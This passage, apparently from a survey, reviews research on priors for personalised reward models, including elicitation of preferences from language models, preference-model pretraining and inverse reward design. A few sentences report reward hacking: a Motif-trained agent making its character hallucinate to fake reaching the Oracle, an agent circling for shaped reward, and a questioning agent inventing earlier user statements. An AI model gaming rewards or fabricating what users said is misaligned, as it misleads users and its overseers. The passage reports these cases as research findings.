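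Some newcomers have already written reviews or posts. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) trained a small network to pick, from many candidate answers, the one closest to what a person would have written. They report that it performs as well as personalised reward models without labelled comparisons. Their main measure, word overlap with the person's own text, captures style better than what the person wants done.

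### Comparisons in context, and response times

A transformer that learns in context, as ICPO does, can also adapt to new people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple version of this model can stay biased no matter how many comparisons it receives.

The proof concerns a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention. The transformer averages the newcomer's comparisons and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix learned from earlier people. Suppose the options have only one feature and always differ by 1 on it. If choosing the better option counts as +1 and choosing the other counts as −1, a person with weight 1 has an average of 0.46 and a person with weight 4 has an average of 0.96. Multiplying by 2.16 gives the right weight for the first person but only 2.1 for the second. The model therefore expects the second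 person to choose the better option 89% of the time, when the true rate is 98%. With several features, this distortion can affect some weights more than others and lead to wrong choices.

Sun and colleagues remove the bias by adding response times. In the psychological model they use, evidence builds up towards one of two decisions, faster when the difference in reward is larger. A person with weight 4 takes about half as long to decide as a person with weight 1. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives a number exactly proportional to the weight, so a fixed matrix can convert it correctly for anyone.

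The tests used simulated people and 42 real participants who chose between pairs of foods. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted the choices of simulated people from an unfamiliar population with 69% accuracy when given only comparisons, and 88% when also given response times. For real participants outside the training group, accuracy after 16 choices was 63% without response times and 71% with them.

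The proof shows a weakness of the fixed matrix, not of binary comparisons. Sun and colleagues attribute the bias to the comparisons, which they say discard the strength of a preference. But under the Bradley–Terry model, how often a person chooses the better option reveals how strongly they prefer it, and a logistic regression on the same comparisons would eventually find the right weights. Response times may still help when there are few comparisons, as the food experiment suggests, but they are hard to interpret when a person has to read two long answers before choosing.

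### Five questions to a new user

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), which comes closer to hierarchical Bayes. CAPE learns how preferences correlate across a population and uses those correlations to guide its questions to new users. The paper gives the example of two people who ask how to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail, while a patient without medical training wants plain advice, and neither will say so unless asked.

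The offline stage uses complete preference profiles from earlier users. A profile records which criteria a person cares about, such as humour or formal definitions, and whether they want more or less of each. For every criterion, a Bayesian linear regression learns to predict a person's preference from their answers about other criteria. Another version sorts people into types and learns the typical preferences of each type.

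The online stage requires no retraining for a new user. The program asks five questions and, after each answer, updates its predictions for all the remaining criteria. It then picks the criterion with the highest information gain or the most uncertain answer, depending on which rule worked better in validation. For example, it might next ask about humour if the user strongly wants a conversational tone, or about formal definitions if the user strongly dislikes one. After the fifth answer, the program predicts the whole profile and passes it to the language model GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

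Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with 100 problems of each kind and 50 simulated users per problem. They held out a fifth of the problems for testing. The program could ask about 15 criteria, of which a typical user cared about two to four. GPT-4.1 also judged how well each response suited the user. In the table, 0 is the score of a response written without any information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written with the user's full profile.

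| Method | Questions | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

The reinforcement learning agent was a language model with 8 billion parameters that learned what to ask by trial and error. CAPE has about 12,000 parameters, roughly 29 for each of 400 criteria. The larger model needed 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE to reach the same score on the maths problems, and 7 times as many on the medical ones. On the social and common-sense problems, it scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. It also adapted less to users' answers. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE asked them different next questions in 39% to 62% of cases, compared with 0%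 to 28% for the reinforcement learning agent.

Most of CAPE's score comes from its prior. Assuming that every user has average preferences scores 75.5 with no questions, and the five questions raise that by about 5 points, to 80.8, so the comparison with 68.5 overstates their value. Choosing the questions well adds even less, since five chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations between criteria, scores stayed near the population average however many questions the program asked.

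### Exponential and polynomial data needs

Bose and colleagues argue that the reinforcement learning agent's difficulty comes from the form of its feedback. It asks T questions and then receives one score for the final response, which doesn't show which questions were useful. With C criteria, the number of possible sequences of questions is

C × (C − 1) × … × (C − T + 1)

There are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions for 15 criteria, and about 1.9 million for 20 criteria. The number grows exponentially with T, and the best sequence also depends on the user's answers.

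A complete profile provides a separate label for every criterion. With K types of people, C criteria and V possible answers per criterion, the type-based version of CAPE has about K × C × V probabilities to learn. The number of profiles it needs grows in proportion to that product, and each profile takes up to C questions to collect. The total number of questions needed to collect the profiles is therefore polynomial in C. It doesn't depend on T, because the program learns what people want before anyone decides how many questions to ask.

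This explains the results well, but it does not prove that every reinforcement learning method needs exponentially many samples. An agent that generalises from one sequence to similar ones does not have to try every sequence. The standard lower bounds that Bose and colleagues cite are polynomial in the number of states. The exponential growth comes from counting every possible history of questions and answers as a separate state. CAPE also requires complete profiles, so earlier users have to answer a long questionnaire.

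All the users in these experiments were simulated. The simulation followed a benchmark that its designers had checked against human judgements, but real people give noisier answers and change their minds, and their preferences may be less neatly correlated. The simulated users gave only minimal answers. When Bose and colleagues tried more talkative ones, the reinforcement learning agent learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

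### People unlike the population

Critics object that population priors serve unusual people worst. In the Gaussian model, suppose again that households differ with a standard deviation of 1 and ratings scatter with a standard deviation of 2. After n ratings, using the prior gives a smaller expected error than averaging the owner's ratings if the owner's true value is within √(2 + 4/n) of the population mean, and a larger one if it is farther away.

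| Ratings so far | The prior hurts owners farther from the mean than | Share of households |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 standard deviations | 1% |
| 4 | 1.7 standard deviations | 8% |
| 16 | 1.5 standard deviations | 13% |

After four ratings, the prior halves the typical error for an average owner, from 1.0 to 0.5. For an owner three standard deviations from the mean, it raises the error from 1.0 to 1.6. The objection is therefore right even when the prior describes the population perfectly. As owners give more ratings, the prior hurts a larger share of them, but the harm to each shrinks towards zero.

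The usual alternative, however, is one reward model for everyone, which is worse for minorities. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A model that can't tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which disappoints 49% of them every time, or alternate, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A population prior at least lets people in the minority move the model away from the average.

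Simulations support this. LoRe beat a single model by 3 points when simulated users had fairly similar preferences and by 7 points when their preferences were very different. Barreto and colleagues found that their model lost almost no accuracy as simulated users became more diverse, as long as it had at least 32 features.

There is less evidence from real people. Cai and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the tenth of PRISM newcomers for whom it was least accurate. Meta reward modelling scored 37.9% for this group, compared with 64.9% overall and 50% for guessing. Chance could explain much of that gap, because each person had only about three conversations in the test data. If a model were right 65% of the time for every person, and each person had ten test comparisons, it would still score about 37% on the lowest-scoring tenth. The measure also groups people by how badly the model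 did, so it doesn't show whether the model is less accurate for people of a certain age or from a certain country.

Cai and colleagues also tried to help these people by giving more weight in training to those with the largest errors. This raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth by only 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs. Focusing on the hardest 10% of people in each training batch worked less well than focusing on the hardest half, even for the worst-served people. Some of these people may have unusual but consistent preferences, which extra training can capture, while others may contradict themselves.

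CAPE's results provide little evidence about rare preferences, because Bose and colleagues removed any criterion that fewer than three users cared about. The program could also stereotype users, since it fills in most of a person's profile from what similar people wanted. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a response relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct the inference. For someone unlike the population, a direct correction is more useful than another answer from which the program has to infer preferences.

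## Can a language model supply the prior?

A company selling its first tidying robot has no data from earlier owners, so it can't use hierarchical Bayes to fit a population prior. But people have written a great deal about broken glasses, guests and housework, and language models learn from much of this text. Researchers have tried to turn what the models learn into a prior by training them further on public votes, asking them for the prior's numbers, and having them score an agent's behaviour.

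### Pretraining on public votes

On question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange, readers vote answers up or down, so any two answers to the same question form a preference comparison that nobody had to pay for. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used such data for an extra training stage called preference model pretraining. They trained a language model on millions of comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia comparisons, the worse text was an edit that someone had reverted as suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the model on a small set of comparisons for the task they cared about.

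The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. With 500 comparisons for fine-tuning, the extra stage clearly helped models above about 1 billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still gained, but less. These results are averages over tests of summarising, common sense and ethics, most of which had little in common with forum votes.

Askell and colleagues got better results when they pretrained the model on labeled answers instead of training it to score answer A above answer B. The model learned to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and B higher with "bad" than with "good". This raised accuracy by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 comparisons and 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000. Their explanation is that ordinary comparisons teach the model a full ranking of texts, which fine-tuning has to undo if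 the new task ranks them differently.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, did this on a much larger scale. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums and tested how often it correctly predicted chatbot users' choices. Its accuracy was 62.8% after training on Stack Exchange, 60.2% on Quora and 55.1% on Reddit. Training only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave 62.9%, so the model had learned something about good answers that didn't depend on the topic. They then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange comparisons.

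On tests with planted errors or off-topic answers, all three models kept improving as the training data grew. On mathematics, coding and factual questions, the largest model improved on every test and the smallest on none. But when the "right" answer was the one that a chatbot user, a trained annotator or GPT-4 had preferred, the error soon levelled off or rose as the data grew. On these tests, the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion one.

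Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that writing style is responsible. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when forum readers had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy on the shorter-answer cases rose with training, so it came to rely less on length, which lowers its scores on tests whose judges like long answers. After a correction for length and formatting, the largest model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still brought no improvement. The correction also barely changed the results on the trained annotators' test, so style can't be the whole explanation.

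Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that people also disagree with one another. This disagreement limits any model that can't tell users apart, whatever its size.

Pretraining still gave fine-tuning a better starting point. The table shows the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model without and with pretraining, after fine-tuning on three datasets of different sizes.

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
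|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' choices | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Correct mathematical answers | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Spotting well-written but wrong answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

With pretraining, 7,000 comparisons gave better results on every row than 100,000 without it. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this doesn't measure exactly how much feedback pretraining saves. With 7,000 comparisons, the gain was smallest for users' choices, the only row that measures personal preference. There was no consistent gain on safety tests.

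Like other priors that lie in a network's starting weights, this one is hard to inspect.

### Asking for the numbers

An explicit prior avoids that problem. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) get one by describing a prediction task to a language model and asking for a mean and standard deviation for each feature's weight. They repeat the request in 100 wordings and mix the resulting Gaussians into a single prior. Their tasks are mostly medical. In one, a simple model predicts urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. With the elicited prior, the model needed only about 15 labels to match its best accuracy with an uninformed prior, and the study would have reached that accuracy 220 days sooner. These data were private, so the language model could not have memorised them. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo often gave a mean of 0 and a standard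 deviation of 1, and its prior did no better than an uninformed one.

Preferences add a difficulty because the weights in a reward function have no natural units, so a language model has little basis for choosing between −0.2 and −2 as a traveller's weight on journey time. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) instead ask the model to express preferences as amounts of money.

One of their datasets records how Swiss travellers chose between a train, a car and a proposed high-speed line called Swissmetro. The prompt describes the choice and the traveller, for example a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class. It asks how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay to take a train or a car instead of Swissmetro if time and cost were equal.

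The program then converts the answers into weights. It fixes the weight on cost at −1, measured per standard deviation of the costs in the survey. The weight on time is

β(time) = −(francs per hour / 60) × (standard deviation of times / standard deviation of costs)

Suppose the answer is 30 francs an hour, or 0.5 francs a minute, and the standard deviations are 60 minutes for journey time and 40 francs for cost. The weight on time is then −0.5 × 60/40 = −0.75. A journey that takes an hour longer but costs 40 francs less scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 higher, so a traveller with these weights would choose it 56% of the time.

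Next, the program puts a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 around each weight, with no correlations between them. After each real choice, it updates this prior by Bayes' rule with the likelihood

P(option j) = exp(xⱼ · β) / Σ exp(xₗ · β)

where xⱼ lists the features of option j, β lists the weights, and the sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If prices make no sense for a task, the language model rates each feature from −100 to 100 instead.

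Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, with 100 people held out from each. The London data record real trips, and the rest come from surveys of hypothetical choices. The language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model with 32 billion parameters, and it answered once per person. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's choice before seeing any of their choices. Every method except the uninformed prior also received the person's profile.

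| Choice | Uninformed prior | AutoElicit | Direct prediction | Agentic-Priors | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8% | 68.5% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London travel | 21.6% | 45.7% | 44.1% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 51.5% | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.7% | 41.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 41.1% | 49.4% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
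| Beer | 35.1% | 35.3% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.7% | 56.1% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains are somewhat inflated, because the uninformed prior did worse than guessing on both travel datasets. It averages over weights centred on zero, which favours options with extreme features, such as very long journeys. Guessing would score 35% and 25% on the travel datasets, and Agentic-Priors beat those scores by about 27 and 37 points.

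Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on three datasets: London travel, electric cars and beer. On Swiss travel, it was significantly less accurate than the version of AutoElicit without the traveller's profile, but its difference from the version in the table could be due to chance. AutoElicit was at a disadvantage in this test because its code doesn't request intercepts, which in the London data include a person's general preference for driving over walking.

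For direct prediction, the same language model read the person's profile and earlier choices and gave a probability for each option, with no explicit prior. Direct prediction was never significantly better than Agentic-Priors and was up to 18 points less accurate. On four datasets, it fell further behind as the model received more choices. Capstick and colleagues offer a possible reason, having found that language models follow Bayes' rule only inconsistently when they update their predictions after seeing examples.

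### How long the advantage lasts

On the London travel, electric car and beer datasets, the accuracy gain over the uninformed prior disappeared after a single choice. For Chinese car buyers, it shrank to between 1 and 3 points. On the other three datasets, a gain of 2 to 4 points remained after 6 to 12 choices. In London, one trip may be enough to show whether someone usually drives or walks, which leaves little for the prior to add.

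The gain lasts longer when measured by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the method gave to the option the person chose. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on which option gets the highest probability, log-loss penalises misplaced confidence. A choice given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6.

Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many survey respondents the prior could replace. They fitted hierarchical Bayes to surveys of increasing size and noted the size at which it began to outperform Agentic-Priors.

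| Choice | Respondents replaced, by log-loss | Respondents replaced, by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, China | 6 | 3 |
| Cars, United States | 7 | fewer than 2 |
| Swiss travel | 10 | 6 |
| Credit cards | 12 | 4 |
| London travel | 18 | fewer than 6 |
| Electric or petrol car | 18 | fewer than 3 |
| Beer | 38 | 65 |

Each respondent made between 6 and 17 choices, so the prior replaces roughly 90 to 300 answers, measured by log-loss. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that language-model data costs $1.30 per comparison, and at that rate the answers would cost about $110 to $400. The company would pay for them only once, since the survey's results would serve every later customer. A language model's prior is therefore most useful for the first few customers, or for a task too rare to justify a survey.

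The method had most trouble with the Chinese car buyers. It predicted their choices correctly more often than the uninformed prior did, but its log-loss was worse, at 1.150 compared with 1.100. It also did slightly worse with each buyer's profile than without. The same questionnaire caused no such trouble in the United States. The gap of 0.05 could be due to chance, and hierarchical Bayes also predicted Chinese buyers poorly, even with data from 348 others. Still, a company that relied on the prior's probabilities there would not have benefited. The estimate that the prior replaces six respondents is also misleading here, because priors built from surveys of fewer than six people are themselves badly overconfident.

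### Stated ranges that are too narrow

Arcanjo and colleagues first tried to get the width of the prior from the language model by asking it for a plausible range for each amount as well as a best guess. These ranges were so narrow that the program barely learned from a traveller's choices, so the researchers chose the standard deviation of 1 themselves. The table shows the results on Swiss travel.

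| Width of the prior | Accuracy before any choices | Log-loss before any choices | Log-loss after six choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated ranges | 66.5% | 0.883 | 0.842 |
| Stated ranges, 16 times wider | 54.7% | 0.975 | 0.618 |
| Spread of eight repeated answers | 70.1% | 0.821 | 0.765 |
| Fixed standard deviation of 1 | 62.5% | 0.853 | 0.624 |

The ranges had to be about 16 times wider before the program learned as fast as it did with the fixed width. A Gaussian prior that is 16 times too narrow has the weight of 256 times as many observations as it should, because that weight is inversely proportional to the square of the width. If the tidying robot's prior should have the weight of four ratings, this error would give it the weight of 1,024, and its owner would never give enough ratings to correct it.

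Before any choices, the narrow priors are more accurate than the fixed width, so a designer who tested only this cold start would probably choose one of them. Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem either, because the spread of the answers reflects how consistently the language model responds, and it can give nearly the same wrong answer about a traveller eight times. The fixed width has a small advantage in this comparison because Arcanjo and colleagues selected it using data from other Swiss travellers.

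AutoElicit does take its standard deviations from the language model, and its results also suggest overconfidence. Its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets, including credit cards, where it was 15 points more accurate.

Data from a population give a better width for the prior. When Arcanjo and colleagues replaced their fixed width with the variances and correlations from hierarchical Bayes, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points before the program had seen any choices, but the program learned faster on every dataset except Swiss travel. On credit cards, accuracy after 11 choices rose from 70.9% to 77.5%, close to the 77.9% that hierarchical Bayes reached. A language model can therefore supply a usable first guess, but its ranges are a poor guide to how much people differ.

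### Scoring behaviour when rewards are rare

When the environment rarely gives a reward, a language model can judge the steps in between. The idea goes back to *Motif* (2023), in which a language model compared messages from the dungeon game NetHack and a reward model learned from its preferences. *SENSEI* (2025) extended the method to images. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early result that showed a danger of such rewards. An agent trained with Motif was supposed to reach a character called the Oracle, but it collected the reward by making its own character hallucinate, so that something beside it looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this loophole, perhaps because they explored less.

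Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested the approach on a real robot arm. Their reward model takes a video of an attempt and the instruction, and outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most robot recordings show only successes, so they created failures by pairing videos with the wrong instruction, such as a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction to put it on a shelf, or by cutting videos off before the robot had finished. They then fine-tuned vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 scored examples.

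On a test of 2,831 attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores were off by 0.67 on average, the smallest error among 22 models. GPT-5 was off by 0.81, and the 8-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning by 0.89. Without the artificial failures, the 4-billion-parameter model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

The arm then practised two new tasks for 6,000 steps each, with a score only at the end of each attempt. The table shows how often it succeeded in 20 trials afterwards.

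| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

An attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so the reward model replaced at least 86 human judgements per task. On the monkey task, the reward model led to 10 successes out of 20, compared with 2 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The gap between the reward model and the human reward could be chance, because there were so few trials. Although the Gemini model is designed for robotics, it hardly helped as a source of reward on this task, so general ability with images and text was evidently not enough.

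Scoring every stage of an attempt may speed up only the early part of training. In *WoVR* (2026), a robot that received continuous progress scores from a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model improved faster at first than one scored only on success or failure. Both ended at a similar level, and collecting experience took about three times as long with the progress scores.

A language model can also write the reward function as code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 do this for small grid worlds. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment rewards only reaching the goal. In one condition, the agent used the model's first draft. In another, the agent practised briefly with the draft. The model then received the results, along with warnings about likely faults, and revised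 the code up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Grid world | No extra reward | First draft | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The first drafts averaged 58.3% on DoorKey with a standard deviation of 47 points, so most of them must have either solved the task or failed almost completely. One failed draft gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. A hundred such steps give a total reward of 2, while the environment gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. In FourRooms and LavaGap, the agent did better with no extra reward.

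Much of the benefit of revision seems to come from a list of common mistakes in the prompt. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, scores fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding back the list, but no specific warnings, raised them to 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang, Tang and colleagues also tried giving the model the list and full technical instructions before its first draft. Revision then had no statistically reliable advantage on either task with Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

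A reward of this kind differs from a Bayesian prior in an important way. Evidence gradually outweighs a prior, but the agent goes on maximising an added reward for as long as it trains. One kind of addition is harmless:

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is an estimate of how promising a state is, s′ is the state after s, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, these rewards sum to zero around any loop, so an agent gains nothing by walking in a circle. More generally, adding a reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. The model's code was not restricted to this form, so a bad draft could change which policy was best.

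### Knowledge of the task and of the person

All of these methods rely mainly on what a language model has learned about tasks. Arcanjo and colleagues tested this by replacing each person's profile with a general description, such as "a Swiss intercity traveller". Accuracy before any choices were observed fell by 15 points on London travel, 8 on beer and 7 on Swiss travel. It rose by 1 to 4 points on the other four datasets, but only the rise on credit cards was statistically reliable.

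The London profiles state whether a person has a driving licence, a car or a free travel pass, and the beer profiles state how often the person buys beer. These facts limit or describe what the person does. The credit card profiles contain only age, gender and income, and the language model apparently drew the wrong conclusions from them. Hierarchical Bayes also gained little from profiles except on London travel and beer, so the problem is partly the profiles themselves.

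A language model also needs to be told the goal. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), a language model compared short clips of an agent in a grid world without knowing the agent's mission. It marked down a clip in which the agent picked up an object because it assumed the agent only had to walk somewhere. If the mission was to fetch that object, the label was backwards. A reward model trained on such labels predicted preferences with 50.2% accuracy, about the same as chance. The tidying robot has a similar problem if nobody has told it whether guests are coming.

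Increasing model size has so far improved judgements of correctness more than predictions of people's preferences. WorldPM's largest model was much better than its smaller ones at recognising correct answers, but little better at predicting subjective choices. Access to tools can also matter. When Dong and colleagues asked language models to compare paths through their DarkRoom grid, Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly because they miscounted visits to the goal. GPT-4.1, which could run code to count the visits, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly.

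For elicited preferences, Arcanjo and colleagues tried seven other open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, each on up to three of the datasets. Most came within 4 points of Qwen3-32B's accuracy, and the smallest was 2 points behind on Swiss travel. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, which gave such implausible amounts of money that its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on two datasets. Its successor, Gemma 4, didn't have this problem. Nobody in these experiments asked one of today's largest models for a person's preferences, so we don't know whether such a model would state more realistic ranges or make better use of a profile.

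## Does a prior make exploration safer?

An agent that learns by trial and error learns what people object to by doing it. The tidying robot that used Thompson sampling worked quickly on seven days out of ten, and if its owner valued care, the robot could learn this only by breaking a few things. Regret measures such a loss as a number that later rewards can outweigh, but the owner may not think they make up for a broken heirloom.

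A prior can prevent some of these accidents by predicting which actions people will mind before the robot has tried any of them. It can also identify where the robot lacks knowledge, so that the robot holds back or asks. This second use only requires the prior to be wide enough where knowledge is lacking, whereas predicting harm requires it to be right about people.

### Predicting harm from similar actions

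Under an independent prior, a robot scolded for dropping a glass learns nothing about dropping vases. A kernel, which is a formula for how similar two outcomes are, lets the robot apply the lesson to vases too. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked whether learning is safer when the kernel matches people's idea of similarity.

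The researchers adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from a public dataset of moral judgements. The actions range from stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper to wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Twenty people rated every action for morality on a scale from 0 to 100, and other groups of twenty rated the same actions for nine other qualities, such as fairness and compassion. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were, giving at least 20 judgements for each of the 1,225 pairs. The average judgement for each pair served as the kernel.

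The agent then had 1,000 turns with 25 of the actions. On each turn it chose one of ten options by Thompson sampling and received a reward close to the average human rating. Actions rated below 50 counted as bad. Afterwards the agent chose among the other 25 actions without further learning. For comparison, Wynn and colleagues tried a kernel that treats two actions as similar if their descriptions are about equally long. The table shows the number of bad actions in 1,000 turns.

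| Source of the reward | Learning, human kernel | Learning, length kernel | New actions, human kernel | New actions, length kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 38 | 594 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 15 | 530 | 3 | 430 |
| Honesty | 35 | 633 | 75 | 547 |
| Compassion | 57 | 650 | 410 | 562 |
| Length of the description | 72 | 31 | 476 | 531 |

The gap between the human kernel's 38 and the length kernel's 594 is weak evidence for the value of human similarity judgements. Rewards differed from the average rating by only about one point, so an agent can learn almost exactly what people think of an action from a single trial. An agent with no kernel that remembered each result would take each bad action about once. Its total would be at most 25 bad actions, plus any turns on which all ten options are bad, so the human kernel's 38 isn't clearly better. The length kernel did so badly because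 it made the agent expect similar ratings for unrelated actions, even after it had tried them.

Actions the agent has never tried are the better test, because it can't rely on memory to choose among them. With the human kernel, it chose an immoral one on fewer than 2% of turns, but for compassion it chose badly on 41%. The same similarity judgements evidently prevent some harms much better than others.

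Wynn and colleagues also built kernels from 20 language and embedding models. GPT-4's similarity ratings agreed best with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.40, while those of Doc2Vec, an older model, were among the worst at 0.06. On new actions, agents whose kernels agreed more closely with people's ratings tended to make fewer immoral choices (a correlation of −0.69). During learning the correlation was weakly positive (+0.14), and the same happened for compassion, integrity and loyalty. The agents with more human-like kernels took more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0. A count of bad actions doesn't show this difference in severity, which matters more to the people affected.

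The evidence on speed comes from more than 2,300 simulated runs with invented morality scores, in which Wynn and colleagues corrupted the kernel to varying degrees. The more accurate the kernel, the sooner the agent settled on the most moral option, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.74 for three learning algorithms. Past a certain level of corruption, the agents did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling without a kernel. But the intact kernel was derived from the morality scores themselves, so it already contained much of the information the agent had to learn. Kernels based on real similarity judgements will probably speed up learning less.

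In a final experiment, nine language models, including GPT-4, chose actions directly after reading a list of earlier actions and rewards. Most averaged fewer than one bad action per run, and the worst averaged 2.9. For familiar wrongs like stealing, the prior a language model acquires in training is enough to prevent nearly all the mistakes. However, the ratings were averages over English-speaking Americans, so the experiment doesn't cover actions that only one owner would mind.

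### Treating the stated reward as evidence

No list of familiar actions covers everything a robot may encounter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward function scores short routes above long ones and dirt above grass, and it works well where she tests it. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought of. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight into it.

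Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she chose it because it leads to good behaviour in the environment where she tested it:

P(stated reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ)

The true reward is a weighted sum of features, and φ lists the feature totals, such as the number of steps on grass, that the stated reward function produces in the test environment. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior over the weights.

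The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is difficult to compute. It differs for every w, and computing it exactly means solving a planning problem for each reward function that Alice could have written. In one approximation, the robot in effect works out how it would behave in the test environment under the stated reward, treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

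No route in Alice's test environment crosses lava, so the likelihood is the same for every weight on lava, and the posterior for that weight equals the prior. The robot becomes more certain about dirt and grass but stays uncertain about anything Alice never tested. If she left lava out of her reward function, that is not evidence that she considers it harmless.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

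A robot that maximises expected reward ignores this uncertainty. Suppose the prior for the weight on lava is spread evenly from −1 to 1. Its mean is 0, so the robot treats lava as if its weight were certain to be 0. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that does best on average is the one optimal for the mean reward. Two priors with the same mean therefore lead to the same plan, however much they differ in width.

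Expected reward takes into account how bad a possible harm is. Suppose the tidying robot finds a half-finished jigsaw on the table. Clearing it away has a reward of 2 if the owner doesn't mind and −10 if the owner does, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the owner minding. The expected reward is 0.8, more than the 0 for leaving the jigsaw alone, so the robot clears it away. If the −10 were −30, the expected reward would be −1.2 and the robot would leave it. The robot can also ask first. If the annoyance of being asked reduces the reward by 0.2, asking raises the expected reward to 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6, because the robot then clears the jigsaw away only with permission. So maximising expected reward ignores uncertainty only if the robot cannot learn more before it acts.

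For a robot that can't ask, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the average with the worst case. The robot draws a set of weights from its posterior and picks the route with the highest value of

min over sampled w of w·φ(route)

For the jigsaw, the worst case is −10, so the robot leaves it alone. This rule is more cautious when the sample is larger. Ten draws include a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 about 65% of the time, and a hundred draws almost always include it.

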